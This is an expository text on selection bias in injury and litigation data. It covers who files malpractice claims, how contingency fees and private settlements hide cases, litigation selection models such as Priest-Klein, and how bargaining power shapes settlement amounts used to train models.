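In Colorado, Studdert and his co-authors compared 109 patients who were injured by negligent care but made no claim with 256 patients who claimed over treatment in the same year. The mean age was 60 for the non-claimants and 41 for the claimants. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans, covered 58% of the non-claimants and 16% of the claimants. The injury had caused only minor disability for 47% of the non-claimants and 18% of the claimants.

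These traits overlap, so the researchers also calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of not claiming in two groups while holding the other measured traits constant. The odds were 7.0 times as high for patients aged 75 and over as for those aged 18 to 44, and 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, as for the privately insured. They were 6.3 times as high for patients with minor disability as for those with major disability. Low income had an odds ratio of about 2, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.2, so the effect could be due to chance. The researchers inferred each patient's income from age and postcode, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

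*Do the poor sue more?* (1993), which draws on the New York records, gives stronger evidence on income. It matched each of 51 claimants with five non-claimants who had comparable injuries, or none. Poor patients had about a fifth of the odds of claiming that other patients had, and uninsured patients about a tenth. Race and gender had no independent association with claiming. But the RAND survey found no correlation between income and contacting or hiring a lawyer. The results are compatible if poverty mostly stops people before they think of looking for a lawyer. The survey also included car accidents and other injuries for which making a claim is routine, which may help explain the difference.

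Elderly patients claim least, yet Brennan and his co-authors found that negligence accounted for a markedly higher share of their treatment injuries than of younger patients'.

These differences persisted in New Zealand, where patients did not need a lawyer to claim. Elderly patients had a fifth of the odds of claiming, and patients from the most deprived areas had about a third. Māori and Pacific patients also claimed less, although the difference for Māori patients was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only injuries that qualified for compensation. Bismark and her co-authors suggest several explanations. Patients may be unable to tell an injury from the illness that brought them to hospital. Some want an apology or an explanation, which New Zealand provides through a separate complaints process. Hospital care is free, and compensation payments are small, with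 a median of NZ$4,305 and nothing for non-economic loss.

Claims were also less likely after a death than after a serious permanent disability, probably because the payment for a death was relatively small. A model that treated frequent claims as a sign of serious injury would therefore rate some disabilities as more serious than death.

Swedish patients claimed for 13% of major preventable injuries after planned hip surgery, but for 0.3% after urgent hip surgery. The urgent patients had a median age of 84, and the researchers suspect that many were less able to understand and act on information about the insurance. Knowledge of such schemes matters in other countries too. *Patterns of malpractice claims and compensation after surgical procedures*, a study of Finland's patient insurance, mentions an osteoarthritis society that tells its members how to file. In Norway, according to *Compensation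 claims in pediatric orthopedics in Norway between 2012 and 2018*, about 200 patients filed in 1988, when the national scheme began, and 5,676 did in 2018, a 28-fold rise that more harmful care alone cannot explain.

### How a lawyer's fee screens claims

An American who wants to sue a hospital usually needs a lawyer, and most injured people cannot pay one by the hour. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of any money the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. This lets people without savings sue, but because lawyers risk going unpaid, they have to choose cases based partly on how much they expect to earn.

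Suppose a lawyer charges one third of any damages, expects a malpractice case to cost her $40,000 in time and expert witnesses, and gives it a 50% chance of success. A retiree with no wages to lose comes to her with an injury whose pain would bring $90,000 in damages. Her expected fee is 0.5 × $30,000 = $15,000, so she declines. A worker has the same pain and $300,000 in lost wages. His damages would be $390,000 and her expected fee 0.5 × $130,000 = $65,000, so she accepts.

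In general, a lawyer who cares only about money takes a case when

p × s × D > C,

where p is the chance of winning, s her share, D the damages and C her costs. With the numbers above, damages have to exceed $240,000. The retiree's pain is as bad as the worker's, but it will never appear in a settlement file, a verdict or a training set. The worker's pain will appear, attached to a total that is mostly wages.

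*Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees* (Kritzer, 2002) lists as myths the "standard" one-third fee and the belief that lawyers accept most of the cases they are offered. The threshold changes with the fee, but not by enough to help the retiree, since it would still be $200,000 at a 40% share.

Real thresholds seem to be in the same range. In *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, Shepherd (2014) ran the first national survey of lawyers on whether malpractice victims can find representation. More than 450 lawyers responded, according to a summary of her findings, *When attorney wont take your case* (2014). Three quarters of the malpractice lawyers rejected over 90% of the cases they screened. Almost none would take a case worth less than $50,000, even with a 95% chance of winning, and more than half refused anything below $250,000 regardless of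 the odds. A lawyer on a one-third fee who refuses a case certain to win $250,000 gives up about $83,000, so these lawyers must either expect very high costs or have better cases waiting.

The screen also affects which injuries of a given type leave a record. Shepherd concludes from insurance data that 95% of malpractice victims will struggle to find a lawyer unless their damages are much larger than usual for their type of injury. The broken wrists in a malpractice database are therefore likely to involve larger damages than most broken wrists caused by malpractice.

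A lawyer took the supermarket shopper's case because it was cheap to pursue. The lawyer's expected fee from a trial was a third of the $50,400 expected judgment, or $16,800, and a few letters to an insurer cost much less than that. If a surgeon had broken the same wrist and proving it had cost $40,000, the lawyer would have declined. In states that limit damages for pain, people without wages find it even harder to bring a case that would cover a lawyer's costs.

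People who never approach a lawyer probably account for the larger part of the gap in claiming. Shepherd argues that many victims don't claim because no lawyer will take their case. The RAND survey supports her to some extent, since lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than double the rate in a similar RAND study thirty years earlier. But New Zealand has almost the same claiming rate with hardly any lawyers involved, and in the earlier RAND study, *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), only 19% of injured people even considered a liability claim.

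### Disputes that end out of sight

Some people file a claim, find a lawyer and win money, but still leave no record that an outside developer can use. Many American employers, banks and nursing homes put an arbitration clause in their contracts, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The arbitrator's award normally stays out of court files unless one side asks a judge to confirm or overturn it. Whether an injury appears in court data can therefore depend on whether the injured person signed such a clause. A woman who breaks her hip in a nursing home may have signed one the day she moved in, but a passenger with the same injury on a city bus probably hasn't.

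Settlements are private by default. The shopper settled before suing, so no court has a file on her fall. When parties settle after a lawsuit begins, the public file often ends with a dismissal that doesn't state the amount. The agreement may also forbid the claimant from disclosing what she received. A company that expects many similar claims has the most to gain from such a clause, so public data may be scarcest for hazards that injure many people. An insurer can train a model on its own payments, but those cover only claims against its own customers.

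Private settlements also cause errors in the records of cases that do have a court file. Courts give each finished case a disposition code that records how it ended. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that these codes are "frequently wrong", and instead uses a language model to extract the outcomes of 102,721 American civil cases from the filings. By its count, plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%.

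Reading the filings does not fully solve the problem. Lera and his co-authors count a case as a settlement only when the record identifies it as one, and they count a dismissal that ends the case as a loss for the plaintiff, so a confidential settlement would count as a loss if the case's papers mentioned only the dismissal. They cite an earlier estimate that about two thirds of cases in two federal districts settled. The courts and types of case differ, so the gap between 34% and two thirds does not measure the error, but it is large enough to worry anyone who uses such labels. Mislabeled settlements distort payment amounts even more. If 100 claimants each received $47,000 and a developer recorded 25 of them as losses with a payment of zero, the average would fall to $35,250.

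A default judgment can also leave a harm out of the record, because the court can decide for the plaintiff without hearing from a defendant who does not respond. Lera and his co-authors describe American state courts as dominated by routine, low-value claims, often brought against people without lawyers by companies that file many such claims. A landlord might sue a tenant for $3,000 in rent when mould in the flat has made the tenant's daughter ill. The mould might have given the tenant a defence or a claim of her own, but she cannot take a day off work to attend court. The record will show that she owes $3,000 and will not mention the mould. Because the same kinds of plaintiff nearly always win, a model can learn to predict such outcomes very accurately without learning anything about who harmed whom.

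Jury verdicts are public, but few developers collect them from courthouses. Developers are more likely to buy them from verdict reporters, which are commercial services that compile results for lawyers. When a service depends on lawyers to send in their cases, it is more likely to receive large wins, since a lawyer gains little by advertising a small one. Suppose juries return 90 awards of $50,000 and 10 of $1 million, an average of $145,000. If a verdict reporter records a fifth of the small awards and four fifths of the large ones, its database contains 18 small awards and 8 large ones, and their average is about $342,000, even though every entry is correct.

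Written decisions are similarly incomplete. Trial judges decide many motions in a line or two, and American appeal courts mark many of their opinions as unpublished, which generally means they do not bind later courts. Online databases carry many unpublished opinions, but a developer who trains only on published ones gets mostly the disputes that judges thought would interest other lawyers. A system meant to learn legal reasoning would therefore be trained on few routine cases.

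### Why a missing claim does not mean zero harm

A blank in a claims database can mean that a patient was not hurt, but it can also mean that she did not recognize her injury, blamed nobody, could not find a lawyer or settled in private. A zero payment means that someone made a claim and received nothing, perhaps because the defendant was not at fault. Neither a blank nor a zero payment is therefore enough to conclude that there was no harm.

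Malpractice claims do carry some information about negligence. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* estimates that a patient with a negligent injury is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without one. Counts from Utah and Colorado show a similar gap, with claims from 4 of the 161 patients with negligent injuries (2.5%) and 14 of the other 14,539 (about 0.1%).

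Learning that a patient did not make a claim, however, should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether negligence harmed her. Negligence injured 161 of the 14,700 patients in that sample, or 1.10%. Among the 14,682 who made no claim, it injured 157, or 1.07%.

The Swedish hip infections show how much compensation can be missing from claims records. Reviewers found 150 patients with an infection around the new hip joint, a serious complication, but only 37 of the infections led to a claim. The insurer accepted 36 of those and paid about €5,350 on average. Because it almost always approves such claims, Magnéli and his co-authors estimate that the patients who didn't claim missed out on about €600,000 in total. *Patient claims in prosthetic hip infections*, which compared nationwide infection figures with the insurer's data, also found that most patients with these infections never claimed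 and that almost all who did were compensated. The unclaimed infections were usually the same kind of injury as the claimed ones and would have earned similar payments.

Developers are more likely to fill these blanks with zeros by accident than on purpose. This can happen when they divide total payments by the number of people treated or injured, which looks like a sensible way to get an average cost. Suppose the average Swedish payment of €5,220 applies equally to both groups of hip patients, and that 13% of injured planned-surgery patients file claims but only 0.3% of injured urgent-surgery patients do. A major preventable injury then costs the insurer an average of about €680 in the planned group and €16 in the urgent group. A hospital system that used these costs to decide where to send its best nurses would neglect the 84-year-olds having urgent surgery, and their injuries would become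 more common without making the payment data look any worse.

Dropping the blanks avoids that error, but the model then learns only from people who claimed. To find out how many people are missing and who they are, a developer needs a separate count of injuries, such as one from a review of hospital records. Reports that hospital staff file after an accident can identify some of them, although *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* found only a weak relationship between such reports and patients' claims. The dataset should then have one field for whether an injury occurred, another for whether anyone claimed and a third for the amount paid, which stays empty when nobody claimed. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the missing amounts, but not after someone has replaced the blanks with zeros and kept no record of which fields were blank.

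## Working out which disputes reach a verdict

A contested claim reaches a verdict only if the two sides fail to settle, which is rare. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) examined 292,689 cases that lawyers closed in Manhattan and the Bronx between 2004 and 2013, and found that courts had decided only 1.3% of them. A developer who trains a model on verdicts relies on this small group of disputes resembling the rest. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in a 1984 article, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, that it does not, and most later research on the question starts from their model.

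### The condition for a trial

Suppose a trial would cost the supermarket shopper $10,000 and the insurer $12,000, while settling would cost each of them $1,000. Both sides believe she has a 60% chance of winning $84,000, so the expected judgment is $50,400. A trial is worth $40,400 to her after costs, so she will accept any settlement of at least $41,400. The insurer expects a trial to cost it $62,400, so it will pay up to $61,400. Any sum between these limits is better for both sides than a trial. They settle on the exact sum by bargaining, and it could be $47,000.

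The range can disappear when the two sides disagree about her chances. Let Pp be the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning, Pd the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and J the amount at stake. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and S is what settling would cost them. With subscripts for each side's own costs, the claimant accepts no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the defendant pays no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. They go to trial when her minimum is higher than its maximum, which simplifies to

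(Pp − Pd) × J > C − S.

The two sides go to trial only if the gap between their estimates of her chance of winning, multiplied by the stakes, is more than they would save by settling. The shopper and the insurer would save $20,000 between them, so her estimate has to be more than 24 percentage points above the insurer's. If she puts her chance at 75% and the insurer puts it at 45%, she will accept no less than $54,000 and the insurer will pay no more than $48,800, so they go to trial. If both are pessimistic about their own chances, they settle easily.

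Priest and Klein assumed that settling saves about a third of the stakes, because American lawyers commonly charge a third. Klerman and Lee reject this assumption in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, their fortieth-anniversary review of the article. A client with a one-third fee agreement pays the third whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee does not measure what a settlement saves. Priest and Klein also assumed that the two sides always settle when there is a deal both would accept, but real negotiators sometimes hold out for too much and end up in court.

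Higher stakes make a trial more likely if costs stay the same. The second shopper, who broke her wrist on the same floor but earns $8,000 a week, would win $126,000. Settling would still save the two sides $20,000, so a gap of 16 points between their estimates of her chance of winning is enough to send her case to trial. High earners would then make up a larger share of verdicts than of the shoppers injured at the supermarket. The effect is weaker if trial costs rise with the stakes, and it could reverse if people become more afraid of losing when more money is involved.

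### Why doubtful disputes are over-represented

Priest and Klein expected large gaps mainly in disputes that either side could win. Suppose a court would hold the supermarket liable if the spill had been on the floor for at least 20 minutes. Each side estimates the time from receipts and witnesses, with errors that follow a normal distribution and have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A side that estimates m minutes will put the shopper's chance of winning at

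P = Φ((m − 20) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

If the shopper estimates 20 minutes, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning, and if the insurer estimates 15, it gives her 16%. That 34-point gap is large enough for a trial. If the spill was fresher, and she estimates 10 minutes and the insurer 5, they still disagree by five minutes, but she gives herself only a 2% chance and the insurer gives her almost none, so they have little to argue about in court. They also have little to argue about if their estimates are 35 and 30 minutes, because both expect her to win.

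If the errors are very small, only disputes close to the 20-minute line go to trial. About as many lie just above the line as just below it, so claimants should win about half the trials. If the courts moved the line to 10 minutes, different disputes would go to trial, but claimants would again win about half. This is Priest and Klein's fifty-percent prediction, and it applies when both sides have the same amount at stake.

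Priest and Klein supported the prediction with graphs and simulations. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the win rate approaches 50% as the errors shrink to zero, for almost any mix of strong and weak disputes. When the errors are larger, selection does not always bring the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial.

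In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 600 are clear and 400 are doubtful. If 1% of the clear disputes and 10% of the doubtful ones go to trial, juries decide 6 clear disputes and 40 doubtful ones. Doubtful disputes are then 40% of all disputes but 87% of the verdicts. If the other 954 disputes all settle, doubtful disputes make up 38% of the settlements, close to their original 40% share.

Suppose also that claimants deserve to win 500 of the 600 clear disputes and half of the doubtful ones. If every dispute went to trial, they would win 70%. In the 46 actual trials they win 25, or 54%. If defendants instead deserved to win 500 of the clear disputes, claimants would win 30% of all disputes and 46% of the actual trials. The large difference between the two sets of disputes becomes a small difference in verdicts, though still in the right direction. Priest and Klein believed that selection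 was strong enough to hide such differences entirely, so that nobody could infer anything about the law or the quality of claims from win rates.

If the clear and doubtful disputes involve equally bad injuries, the 46 juries see a fair sample of injuries, so doubt about who was at fault does not by itself distort the amounts. But suppose the damages average $50,000 in clear disputes and $120,000 in doubtful ones. The average is then $78,000 over all 1,000 disputes and about $111,000 over those that reach a jury. Such a difference between clear and doubtful disputes is plausible, because the two sides can also disagree about the size of a loss. No scan measures chronic pain the way an X-ray shows a broken wrist, so juries may see a disproportionate number of injuries that are hard to value.

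### When one side has more to lose

A supermarket that loses in court may face more than the damages. The verdict could encourage other customers to sue, or appear in the local paper. Say that losing would cost the supermarket $168,000 in total, although the shopper would still receive only $84,000. Lee and Klerman's version of the trial condition for such cases is

αPp − Pd > (C − S) / J,

where J is what the defendant would lose and αJ is what the claimant would gain. Here α is 0.5 and the right-hand side is $20,000 ÷ $168,000, or 0.12. Even if the shopper is certain that she will win, the case goes to trial only if the supermarket puts her chance below 38%. With equal stakes, the limit would have been 76%.

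The supermarket therefore settles the cases it fears losing and defends the ones it expects to win. Most claimants in its trial record will have received nothing, and a model trained on that record could learn to predict that people who fall in supermarkets usually have no case. The effect can also favor the party that sues. A company that sues over a patent may lose the patent, and with it the ability to sue anyone else over it, so it has reason to settle unless its case is strong. In both examples, the side with more at stake should win more of the trials.

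### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides estimate the same facts with similar errors. In later models, one side has private information. For instance, the supermarket may have security footage of the spill that the shopper has never seen.

Suppose that in half of such cases the footage is bad for the supermarket and she has an 80% chance of winning, while in the other half her chance is 40%. She knows these proportions but not which kind of case she has, and she can make one final demand. With the costs used earlier, the supermarket will pay up to $78,200 if the footage is bad for it and up to $44,600 if not. If she demands $44,600, she always gets it and keeps $43,600 after the $1,000 that settling costs her. If she demands $78,200, half of the time she gets it and keeps $77,200, and otherwise she goes to a trial that is worth $23,600 to her after costs. The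 higher demand is worth $50,400 on average, so she makes it.

Every supermarket with bad footage then settles, and every one with good footage goes to trial. Claimants win 40% of the trials, although they would have won 60% if all the cases had been tried. The injury is the same in both groups, but the settled cases are recorded at $78,200 each and the tried cases at either $84,000 or zero, with an average of $33,600.

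The selection changes when the claimant knows more than the insurer. Only she knows how much her wrist hurts, and she may be able to prove it to a jury but not to a claims handler. Suppose the insurer offers every claimant $47,000, a trial costs her $9,000 more than settling, and she has a 60% chance of winning. She will refuse the offer if she expects a jury to award more than about $93,000, because 0.6 × $93,000 − $9,000 is about $47,000. More serious injuries therefore reach a jury, while milder ones settle. A model trained on verdicts would overestimate how bad an ordinary broken wrist is. Training on settlements has a different problem, because the same $47,000 would be attached to many different degrees of pain.

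Economists call these screening models, because the uninformed side uses its offer to separate strong cases from weak ones. In signalling models, the informed side makes the offer. A claimant with a serious injury demands more, and the insurer rejects high demands more often, because otherwise every claimant would make them. Claims for serious injuries again go to trial more often than claims for mild ones, but some serious claims settle.

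When one side has private information, the cases that go to trial thus come from one end of the range, whereas in Priest and Klein's model they come from the middle. If each side knows something that the other does not, close cases may still be more likely to go to trial than extreme ones. Klerman, Lee and Liu, in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that this largely holds when both sides receive imperfect but related information.

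### Testing the models

Researchers usually know very little about cases that settled, so the best tests use the rare records that cover settlements too. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the insurance files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried, and judge whether the doctor had made an error. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one. Insurers apparently settled many of the claims they deserved to lose, so patients whose doctors had made no error were over-represented at trial.

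Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, found an even more direct comparison in medieval England. Crime victims could prosecute the accused themselves, and many settled for a payment. Judges later began ignoring these settlements and asking juries for a verdict anyway. This probably surprised the parties at first, so the verdicts from that period show how cases would have ended if nobody had settled.

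Juries gave verdicts in both settled and unsettled cases, and found the defendant guilty in 82% of one group and 37% of the other. Klerman and Lee's review gives the higher figure for the unsettled cases, but the two figures are probably swapped, because the review also describes the prosecutors' win rate at trial as low, and Helland and colleagues describe the strong cases as the ones that tended to settle. Either way, the difference is far too large for the unsettled cases to have been a random sample. It is less useful for choosing between theories of how cases were selected. The accused had more at stake than the prosecutor, because he usually had to pay a fine to the state, but he also knew better than anyone whether he was guilty. Klerman concluded that the results fit both the explanation based on unequal stakes and the one based on unequal information.

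In *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995), Siegelman and Donohue used the business cycle to test whether selection hides changes in the quality of claims. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, which gives them more reason to sue even when their case is weak. If selection were complete, the additional weak cases would settle and the win rate at trial would stay the same. Among American cases from 1977 to 1988, those filed during recessions were more likely to settle. But workers also won fewer of the cases that courts decided, and changes in the stakes or in the types of case could not explain the fall. Selection therefore did not hide all of the weakness, much as in the example of the 1,000 disputes.

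Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, test the model in Taiwan, where conditions are very different. They obtained records of 798,801 civil cases and analysed about 500,000. Fewer than a quarter had settled, even though they counted every case that a plaintiff withdrew as a settlement. The records also include the amount each plaintiff claimed, which is rarely reliable in American court data. Plaintiffs in Taiwan pay a filing fee of about 1% of the claim, which discourages them from exaggerating it.

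Taiwanese courts have separate procedures for small, medium and large claims, and most lawyers charge a flat fee, so costs vary little within each procedure. This let Chang and Hubbard study how higher stakes affect settlement when costs stay about the same. Within each procedure, larger claims settled less often, as the trial condition predicts. Chang and Hubbard excluded debt collection cases from their main analysis because the outcome is rarely in doubt. About 70% of those cases ended in default judgments, and plaintiffs won everything they asked for in 95%.

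The working paper also found support for the fifty-percent prediction. The published version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (Chang and Hubbard, 2021), kept the finding about stakes but reported "at best weak support" for the prediction. One would expect this in a country where few cases settle, since the model predicts a win rate near 50% only when nearly all cases settle.

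Klerman and Lee reach a similar conclusion in their review of forty years of research. The evidence strongly supports the basic claim that cases which go to trial are not a random sample, but the fifty-percent prediction has much less support. Most studies find win rates that differ from 50%, although Joel Waldfogel found rates close to it in groups of American cases where only about 10% went to trial, and large deviations where trials were more common. The evidence that unequal stakes affect win rates is suggestive but weak. In one study, plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when the defendant had more at stake, and the result was only borderline significant.

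The prediction has a poor record partly because Priest and Klein overestimated how often people settle. They knew that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges dismiss or decide many cases without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. In many other countries it is 20% or lower. Real disputes are therefore far from the limit in which the two sides make almost no errors. Nobody can observe the limit itself, because without errors there would be no trials to study.

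A developer therefore cannot tell whether courts are neutral or biased from the split of wins and losses in a dataset alone. Differences in win rates still carry some information, but using it requires a model of how the cases were selected, which a later section on correcting the data covers.

### The New York closing statements

The best evidence against strong selection comes from the New York records. Since 1957, lawyers in the city who work for a share of the recovery have had to file a closing statement for each case, with the amount of any settlement or judgment. They must file one even if the client abandons the claim or never sues. The statements are confidential, and Helland and his co-authors needed a court order to use them. The statements cover many disputes that do not appear in court records, since lawyers closed 45% of the cases before anyone filed a lawsuit.

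| | Settlements | All court decisions | Decisions that awarded money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 246,540 | 3,849 | 1,130 |
| Average | $89,168 | $92,534 | $315,187 |
| Median | $12,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 90th percentile | $125,000 | $78,845 | $659,772 |

Claimants won only 29% of the cases that courts decided. When losses are counted as zero, the average judgment is within 4% of the average settlement, which suggests that the cases in court were worth about as much as the ones that settled. A developer who collects only successful verdicts could therefore overestimate what a typical case is worth, because the average successful verdict is about three and a half times the average settlement.

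In Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, the researchers built a model that produces this pattern. Both sides agree on the claimant's chance of winning, p, but make independent errors about the damages J. The claimant's estimate is J(1 + ep) and the defendant's is J(1 + ed). Each side also expects a trial to cost a fixed share, g, of the damages it has in mind. They go to trial when

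(p − g)(1 + ep)J > (p + g)(1 + ed)J.

J appears on both sides and cancels, so a dispute over $10,000 is as likely to go to trial as one over $1 million, and the cases in court are a random sample of all disputes. This holds only if trial costs rise in exact proportion to the stakes. J did not cancel in the shopper's case because the saving was a flat $20,000.

The simplest versions of the older models fit the New York data badly. A basic screening model predicts that everyone who settles will receive the same amount. A basic signalling model, calibrated to the observed judgments, predicts an average settlement of $2. But these models fit if the claimant knows more in some cases and the defendant knows more in others, because the two distortions can then offset each other. Priest and Klein's model can also fit with suitable assumptions, as Gelbach (2016) helped to show by rewriting the main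 litigation models in a common form. Helland and his co-authors prefer the model without selection because it needs the fewest assumptions, but they acknowledge that the data cannot rule out the others.

The match between the averages is also less exact than it looks. A few enormous payments strongly affect both averages. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that chance alone could move the average judgment by about $20,000 in either direction. Formal tests reject the hypothesis that settlements and expected judgments have identical distributions, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000 and $50,000. Helland and his co-authors also mention that bargaining power could conceal selection. If the most valuable cases tend to settle, but defendants are strong enough to settle them cheaply, the two averages could still be equal.

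The averages also combine very different injuries. They could still match if verdicts were higher than settlements for broken wrists and lower for back injuries. Equal averages are also compatible with selection on fault, which the malpractice and medieval studies measured. The New York study is a good reason not to assume that verdict amounts are badly distorted, but it does not show that the verdicts for a particular injury are representative.

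In the same records, claims per resident were highest in low-income areas such as Harlem and the Bronx, which complicates the earlier finding that poor patients rarely file claims. Poorer residents may suffer more injuries or be more willing to pursue a claim worth a few thousand dollars, but the data do not yet distinguish between these explanations.

### What court files reveal about uncertainty

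All of these models depend on how uncertain the outcome is, which researchers normally have to infer from win rates. Lera and colleagues tried to measure this uncertainty directly for their 102,721 American civil cases. At each of 835,190 filings and orders, their model estimates the probabilities that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. They trained it on the earlier cases and tested it on the later ones. It was right for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. The most useful information was the outcomes of similar earlier cases.

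When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it was this confident for only about one document in twenty. More detail about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts in fairly predictable cases but made little difference in the hardest ones. Hard cases also lasted longer, and they were already hard to predict when they began. Uncertain cases therefore make up a growing share of those still open as the years pass. This resembles the selection that Priest and Klein described, but it happens over the whole life of a lawsuit.

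To compare uncertainty with settlement, the researchers calculated the entropy of each forecast,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum when each has a probability of one third. About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third among the least predictable documents.

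Lera and his co-authors warn that the measure itself produces part of this pattern. Settlement is one of three possible outcomes, so a forecast with maximum entropy must give it a probability of about one third. Most near-certain forecasts predict a win or a loss, so few settlements can appear at that end of the scale. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with a measure that considers only wins and losses. Until someone does, the pattern is weak evidence about why people settle.

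Predictable cases have a low settlement rate, although Priest and Klein's model implies that clear disputes should settle most often. Lera and his co-authors suggest that many clear cases involve no real negotiation. A tenant who has no defence may never reply to the lawsuit, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim early. The trial condition assumes that both sides are willing to fight, so it does not describe these cases.

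This changes what a collection of court judgments contains. Suppose 150 of the 600 clear disputes in the earlier example end in a default or an early dismissal instead of a settlement. The courts then produce 196 final decisions, 46 of them jury verdicts. Doubtful disputes supply 87% of the verdicts but only 20% of all the decisions, which is half their share of the original disputes. A developer who puts every judgment into one category could have too many doubtful disputes or too few, depending on how many defendants failed to respond. The developer can tell which only if the dataset records whether each judgment followed a trial, a ruling on a motion or a default.

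## Separating the injury from the bargaining in a settlement

The supermarket shopper would have accepted anything above $41,400, the insurer would have paid up to $61,400, and they settled for $47,000. The broken wrist helped set those two limits, but it can't explain why the payment fell in the lower half of the range. The payment's place in the range depended on who was bargaining, and the limits partly did too.

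### From the expected judgment to the payment

If settling costs nothing, the least the claimant will accept is the judgment she expects minus her trial costs, and the most the defendant will pay is the judgment it expects plus its own trial costs. Economists call the gap between these limits the surplus. If both sides expect the same judgment, the surplus equals their combined trial costs. Shavell (2003) notes in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* that this simple model does not predict where between the limits the two sides will settle.

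The exact sum depends on bargaining power. If m is the claimant's minimum, M is the defendant's maximum and θ is the share of the surplus that the claimant obtains, the settlement is

S = m + θ(M − m).

Delay also affects a settlement, because a judgment may be years away. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 in two years, and a trial would cost each side $15,000, paid now. The expected judgment is $60,000. The defendant discounts at 5% a year, so it values $105 next year the same as $100 today. The expected judgment is therefore worth $60,000 ÷ 1.05² ≈ $54,400 today, and the defendant will pay up to about $54,400 + $15,000 = $69,400 to settle.

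The first claimant has savings and also discounts at 5%. Her minimum is $54,400 − $15,000 = $39,400, so the surplus is $30,000. She takes half of it and settles for $54,400.

The second claimant has the same injury, evidence and chance of winning, but he must borrow at 30% a year to live while he waits. The expected judgment is therefore worth $60,000 ÷ 1.3² = $35,500 to him today, and the lowest settlement he would accept is $20,500. The surplus grows to $48,900 because he values a distant judgment less than the defendant does. He gets a fifth of it, about $9,800, and settles for $30,300.

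| Claimant's interest rate | Claimant's share of the surplus | Claimant's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | $39,400 | $69,400 | $54,400 |
| 30% | Half | $20,500 | $69,400 | $45,000 |
| 5% | A fifth | $39,400 | $69,400 | $45,400 |
| 30% | A fifth | $20,500 | $69,400 | $30,300 |

The higher interest rate alone would lower the settlement by about $9,500, and the smaller share alone by $9,000. Together they lower it by about $24,100. The remaining $5,700 arises because a small share costs the claimant more when there is a larger surplus to divide.

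The two disadvantages often have the same cause. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and delay costs each of them interest. When offers follow one another quickly, a claimant with interest rate r facing a defendant with rate d receives about d / (r + d) of the sum. If both rates are 5%, the claimant receives half. If the claimant's rate is 30% and the defendant's is 5%, the claimant receives 5/35, or about 14%, which is less than the fifth in the example. Real negotiations are more complicated, but a person who urgently needs money is clearly in a weaker position to refuse an offer.

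A patient claimant who takes half the surplus would also settle for $30,300 if her injury would win roughly $55,700 at trial. Someone who sees only the settlement can't tell the two cases apart. More data solves this problem only if bargaining strength is unrelated to the type of injury. In that case, the mix of strong and weak bargainers would be the same for back injuries and knee injuries, and the average settlements could still show which injury is worth more in court. But warehouse workers probably hurt their backs more often than surgeons do, and they are less likely to have savings that let them wait for a better offer. A model trained on thousands of their settlements could wrongly rate back injuries as mild.

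### Risk, urgent bills and borrowed money

The first claimant's minimum of $39,400 assumes that she doesn't mind risk. Most people do, and will accept less than the average value of a gamble to avoid it. Suppose she has $30,000 and her wellbeing depends on the logarithm of her wealth, as in the earlier example about willingness to pay. Losing at trial would leave her with $15,000. To avoid that risk, she would settle for as little as $18,400, with the same 5% discount rate. If she had $300,000, her minimum would be $36,400. If she takes half the surplus in each case, she settles for $43,900 when she has $30,000 and $52,900 when she has $300,000. An insurer with 10,000 open claims can mostly ignore the risk in any one of them.

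Some claimants cannot borrow at any interest rate. If a tenant will lose her flat at the end of the month, a judgment in two years does little for her, however large it is. A claims handler who knows her deadline can make a low offer and wait. Many courts add interest to a late judgment, but she receives it with the judgment, too late to pay the rent.

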